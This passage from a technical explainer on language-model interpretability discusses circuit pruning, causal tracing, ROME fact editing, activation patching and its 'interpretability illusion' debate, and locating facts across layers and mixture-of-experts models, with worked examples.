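The bracket circuit is similar. Removing one of its two most influential MLP parts from the original model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model still predicted closing symbols, but not the right one. These parts seem to play the same role in the model as in the circuit, while other parts establish that something needs closing.

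Some of Drori's circuits, however, did not work the way the model does. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with a pronoun that matched the first name. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The original model chose correctly on 81% of such prompts, so it must have been using the first name.

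In other circuits, some parts took on new roles. One part responded to whether a sentence was a question, which it didn't do in the original model. In another circuit, an attention head that focused on the name in the original model spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. Adding the missing parts back to such a circuit might restore the original roles, but the explanation based on the small circuit would still be false.

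The adversarial test alone cannot distinguish these cases. A researcher whose circuit fails should remove its parts from the original model one at a time, compare each part's activations in the circuit and in the original, and try prompts on which rival explanations predict different answers. Examining the masks that made the circuit fail also helps. If a mask kept one part on and switched another off, the second may normally suppress the first, and both may belong in the circuit.

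Passing the test does not show that a circuit is complete either. The search never switches off the circuit's own parts, so it cannot reveal a backup such as b in the earlier max(a, b) example.

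## What these tests show about where information is stored

Researchers often turn the result of an ablation or a patch into a claim about location, such as "layer 12 stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". A localization claim like this can mean four different things:

- A probe can read the fact from the activations at layer 12.
- On this prompt, the fact reaches the output through layer 12.
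- The weights of layer 12 hold the fact.
- Changing layer 12 changes the model's answer.

Suppose the MLP in layer 5 turns "Eiffel Tower" into "Paris", and the residual stream carries "Paris" unchanged to an attention head in layer 20, which copies it to the end of the prompt. A probe can read "Paris" from the stream at layer 12 because the fact passes through there, even though layer 12's weights play no part. A researcher could still make the model answer "Rome" by altering those weights so that the layer strongly promotes "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up. It would be wrong to conclude from this edit that layer 12's weights originally stored the fact.

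Each claim needs its own test, and each test can mislead in both directions.

| Claim | Most direct test | Why the test may miss it | Why the test may wrongly support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the fact | Train a probe on the activations | The probe is too simple | None, but the network may never use what the probe reads |
| The fact passes through on this run | Ablate the layer, or patch its activations | Other layers make up the loss | The patch opens a route that ordinary runs don't use |
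| The weights hold the fact | Check whether the layer's input lacks the answer and its write supplies it | Several layers each supply a part | The layer only unpacks an answer that earlier layers supplied |
| Changing the layer changes the answer | Edit the layer | The edit is too weak, or later layers undo it | The edit damages something more general |

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method for locating facts, causal tracing. It compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

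1. In the clean run, record every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), so that the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, keep the noise but reset one activation to its clean value, and let everything after it recompute.

The activation's indirect effect is the probability in the restored run minus the probability in the corrupted run. If noise cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.4, half of what the noise removed.

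Across 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered the most at layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6.

The stream at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers wrote, so the peak there does not mean that layer 15 looked up the answer. In a more informative experiment, Meng and colleagues fixed the MLP writes at the subject's last token to their corrupted values, then restored the stream as before. Restoring it in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring it in higher layers helped almost as much as before. Apparently the early stream identifies the subject, but the middle MLP layers must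 then turn this into something that leads to the answer. This is evidence that recall depends on the weights in those layers, but it identifies a range of layers rather than a single one. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact equally well.

Causal tracing is a form of denoising, so it can miss both the inputs of an AND gate and any backups that are inactive in the clean run. Researchers often restore several neighboring layers at once to get a clearer effect, which makes it harder to single out one layer.

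### From tracing to editing

Meng and colleagues used the tracing results to choose where to edit facts. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a lookup table that maps keys to values. The key k is the layer's average hidden activation at the end of the subject's name. The value v is an output that makes the model predict the new answer, found by gradient descent. The edited matrix is

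W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ,

where C records how hidden activations usually vary and Λ is the vector that makes the new matrix return v when it receives k. For any other activation x, the edit adds Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀx, which is usually small unless x resembles k.

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test with 10,000 facts. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts. But the edit only needs a layer whose activations distinguish the subject and whose output can affect the model's answer. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the score of "Paris" and layer 12 adds nothing. An edit that makes layer 12 add 10 to the score of "Rome" will succeed, even though layer 12 never stored the fact and layer 5 still promotes "Paris".

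### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, and facts are best edited where they are stored, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) on GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. They chose 652 facts that the model completed correctly and traced each one, restoring five neighboring MLP layers at a time. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing at each of nine layers separately.

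The score for an edit is the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

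| What the prediction uses | Share of variance in edit scores explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance behind these percentages is probably the drop at the last layer, and tracing had little else to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in these experiments, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on the task that imitated it, which trained the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject. Even on that task, ignoring the trace and editing an early-to-middle layer worked best.

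Hase and colleagues conclude that the two methods address different questions. Tracing tests where activations carry a fact during a run, and editing tests where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up over five or ten others, and that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to. If so, a successful edit isn't evidence of where the fact is stored. They still see some use in tracing because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

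The experiment shows that a fact's route through the network barely predicts where an edit will work. It does not establish which weights store the fact, because neither tracing nor editing measures that directly.

### When a rephrased prompt moves the fact

A fact stored in one layer should stay there when the question is reworded. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a paper about a graphical tool for studying fact editing, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the same facts in GPT-2 XL with several prompts.

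| Prompt | Layer found by causal tracing |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

The trace for the Space Needle's location similarly moved between layers 18 and 14. Benz and colleagues present these as exploratory examples, not a systematic study. The traces for a given fact tended to fall in the same region of the network, so the examples are evidence against locating a fact in a single layer, but not in a range of layers.

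The prompts that gave layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", and a token in GPT-2 can read only the tokens before it. In the clean run, every activation at "The Eiffel Tower" is therefore identical for the two prompts. The weights are also the same, so the fact cannot have moved between layers. The difference in the traced layer must come from the information used at the later words, from the random noise in the corrupted run, or from a trace that peaked at a different token. Anyone who reports a traced layer should average over several phrasings and noise samples.

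The tool also provides an example of an edit that follows a different route from the original fact. Benz and colleagues applied the unembedding to the stream after each layer to see which tokens it favored. In the unedited model, the first hint of South Africa as Elon Musk's birthplace entered the top ten tokens at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. The edit changed the answer, apparently without replacing an entry in the mechanism that had produced the old one.

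### Patches that open a dormant route

Researchers who want a finer location than a whole layer can patch a single direction in its activations. If v is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

original activation + (p′ − p)v,

where p and p′ are the positions along v of the activations on the original prompt and on the other prompt. A method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a v whose patch changes the output in the desired way.

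Such a patch can work even if the network normally sends nothing along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden layer holds (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. Only the third value carries x to the output. The first value also equals x, but the output ignores it. The second value could change the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. The table shows the results of patching from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1.

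| What the patch replaces | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| First and second values together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) gives exactly the output expected for an input of 5, although the value that carries the signal stays at 1. With this patch, the change in the first value activates the second. Patching along (1, −1, 0) has the opposite effect, so the two effects cancel when the patch covers both directions. The cancellation that makes a set of ablations look harmless can therefore occur inside one layer, and patching along only one of the two directions removes the cancellation.

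Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small's ninth MLP layer. The layer lies between the heads that detect a repeated name and the name movers, but it contributes little to choosing the right name. They trained a direction there to carry the order of the two names. Patching it reduced the right name's lead by 46.7%, while patching all of the layer's hidden neurons increased the lead by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A similar direction existed even when they gave the MLP random weights, which suggests that the direction depends more on the layer's position than on anything the layer learned.

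A direction trained in the residual stream, by contrast, reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference on average. With the part that the name movers ignore removed, it still reduced the lead by 127.5%. Patching the whole stream reduced it by 123.6%. The method can therefore find a direction that the network uses.

These results also help explain the findings of Hase and colleagues. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME edits by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the part of that direction that the output matrix maps to zero, the edit scores fell below 0.001. So an edit can succeed through a dormant route in a layer that was not involved in recalling the fact.

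### The reply to the illusion

Makelov and colleagues called such a result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next step, so even a correct direction can have a part with no effect. In the copying network, they remove this part from the direction of the third value, (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that carries the signal appears to fail the test.

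The result of 1.8 depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45, while the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives an output of 5, and the correct direction passes. The direction (1, 1, 0) also passes, because removing its ignored part leaves a vector along the same line. A network with a single output can't show whether the test distinguishes the two directions.

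Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the language-model experiments are stronger. The direction in GPT-2 Small's MLP layer changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure rather than a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components help choose the name, so one that removes almost half of the preferred name's lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. In the factual experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that the direction may only have learned to return one particular answer.

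The two groups largely agree about where the network stores name order, and both sets of results suggest that the MLP carries little of this information. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment, patching a trained direction produced the intended answer 70% of the time in the residual stream after the ninth layer and 4% of the time in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether to call the direction an illusion or an ordinary fact about the network's geometry, but this disagreement matters less than whether anyone uses the patch as evidence of the network's normal route.

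Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest checking a learned direction by comparing its effect with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation has an opposing effect, as in the copying network, where effects of +4 and −4 add up to 0. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such parts.

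Tanyel and Ayvaz looked at individual regions of a sentence at individual layers in six models. In 4,630 of these places, patching the whole activation had no clear effect. Distributed alignment search with its usual training objective still found a direction with a clear effect in 4,300 of them. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess effect disappeared. They advise against treating a learned direction's effect as evidence that the network uses a place if patching the whole activation there has no effect. However, the network may still use such a place, because two parts that it uses could cancel there, or their effect could depend on another part of the prompt. To allow for the second possibility, they also patched each place together with one other region.

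Restoring a whole activation can also be misleading. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies small sets of learned input vectors. Each set makes a model perform one task, but the sets often fail when combined. Transplanting an activation from a working run improved accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases, but further tests found no local mechanism that explained the failures. The paper therefore treats the improvement as an effect of the intervention, not as proof of the route the model normally uses.

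### Facts scattered over many experts

A whole layer may also be the wrong unit. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, studied two such models. In both, the router picks eight of 128 experts in each layer for each token.

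Researchers asked obscure factual questions in 12 to 42 languages and compared the experts that a model used when it answered correctly with those it used when it failed. They discarded experts that were important for many questions and kept at most 25 per question. They then switched off the selected experts and asked the questions again.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts available | 5,760 | 6,144 |
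| Average number switched off | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Correct answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers lost with another question's experts off | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct answers lost with random experts off | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The comparison with another question's experts is the most useful control because it shows that most of the damage was specific to the fact. The selected experts were spread fairly evenly across the layers of GLM-4.5-Air, with a slight concentration in layers 26 to 40. This is evidence against assigning a fact to one layer, although the search left out the first and last few layers. The method can also affect how spread out something looks, as layer masking does for crosscoder features.

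More than half of the correct answers stayed correct after the experts were switched off. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes fell back on redundant routes, so some of the experts that seemed unimportant may have mattered. They note that switching experts off also turned 3% to 4% of wrong answers into right ones, more than the roughly 2% of answers that change between ordinary runs. But switching off random experts produced almost the same gains, so this is evidence of rerouting in general, not of a backup for the particular fact. The search may also have missed some of the experts that mattered. Conditional co-ablation would test the redundancy explanation more directly.

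The method applies only to facts that a model recalls in some languages but not in others. Ablation was much less effective for questions that the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, so well-known facts may be harder to remove. Even where ablation removed an answer, Bandarkar and colleagues do not claim that the experts store the fact, because those experts may only support a step in retrieving it. Making the router favor the same experts in every language did not supply the missing answers.

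### Testing "layer 12 stores this fact"

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and someone traces the fact to the MLP in layer 12. A good measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", which in this invented example is 10 in the intact model.

The first check is a single ablation that replaces the MLP's write at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" with its write for landmarks in other cities. Using several landmarks matters because the strength of an ablation depends on the replacement. If the lead falls to 2, the answer depended on that write. But the layer might only help to identify the tower, so the researcher should also test the model on the tower's height and designer, and on the locations of other landmarks. Damage to all the tower's facts would suggest that the layer identifies the subject, and damage to every landmark's location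 would suggest an even more general role. If the lead falls only to 9, the layer may contribute nothing or another layer may be compensating for the loss. Comparing direct and total effects won't distinguish these two cases when the write is at an earlier token.

The next check is a search for backups by conditional co-ablation, with layer 12 as the primary set. Suppose it singles out the MLP in layer 15:

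| MLP writes ablated | Lead of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Layer 12 | 9 |
| Layer 15 | 9 |
| Layers 12 and 15 | 2 |

Removing layer 15 lowers the lead by 1 in the intact network and by 7 once layer 12 is missing. Layer 12 was therefore relevant, but the answer doesn't depend on it alone. Layer 15 could hold a second copy of the fact, amplify a weak signal from elsewhere, or offset layer 12's effect, and these numbers don't show which. Weakening layer 12 gradually would help distinguish these possibilities. If the search finds no single component that takes over, a group of them still might.

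For two layers, the search already includes the joint ablation, with a joint loss of 8 compared with separate losses that add up to 2. A further joint ablation is useful when there are more candidates, and it needs a control that removes the same number of random components at similar depths. If removing all the candidates eliminates the answer but leaves other facts intact, the model needs at least one component in that set for this fact, but not necessarily all of them. If the answer survives, the set is incomplete or unnecessary. If the model fails at everything, the experiment gives no evidence about where this fact is stored.

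The researcher should then repeat the ablations with other phrasings, and in other languages if the model knows the fact in them. If the losses are similar throughout, the researcher can make a claim about the fact and not just about one sentence. If layer 12 matters for one phrasing and layer 20 for another, the researcher should name a range of layers or limit the claim to particular prompts. This difference would not show that the model has a separate copy of the fact for each phrasing.

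Of these tests, editing gives the weakest evidence about where a fact is stored. If an edit at layer 12 makes the model answer "Rome", the same edit can be tried separately at several other layers. If it works equally well at layers 3, 12 and 25, all three can control the answer, and the edit gives no reason to prefer layer 12 as the location. If it works only at layer 12, that layer is the best of those tested for this editing method, but the reason could be how strongly it writes or its position in the network. A failed edit doesn't show that the fact is absent from a layer, since later layers may have undone the change.

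If the numbers in the table hold across phrasings, the researcher could say that recalling the city depends largely on the MLPs in layers 12 and 15, and that either can mostly make up for the loss of the other. To claim that the weights of layer 12 hold the fact, the researcher would also need evidence that the layer's input identifies the Eiffel Tower without yet containing "Paris", and that the layer adds "Paris" in a form that later layers use. A probe's failure to find "Paris" in the input is only weak evidence that it is absent, because it may be there in a form that the probe can't read.
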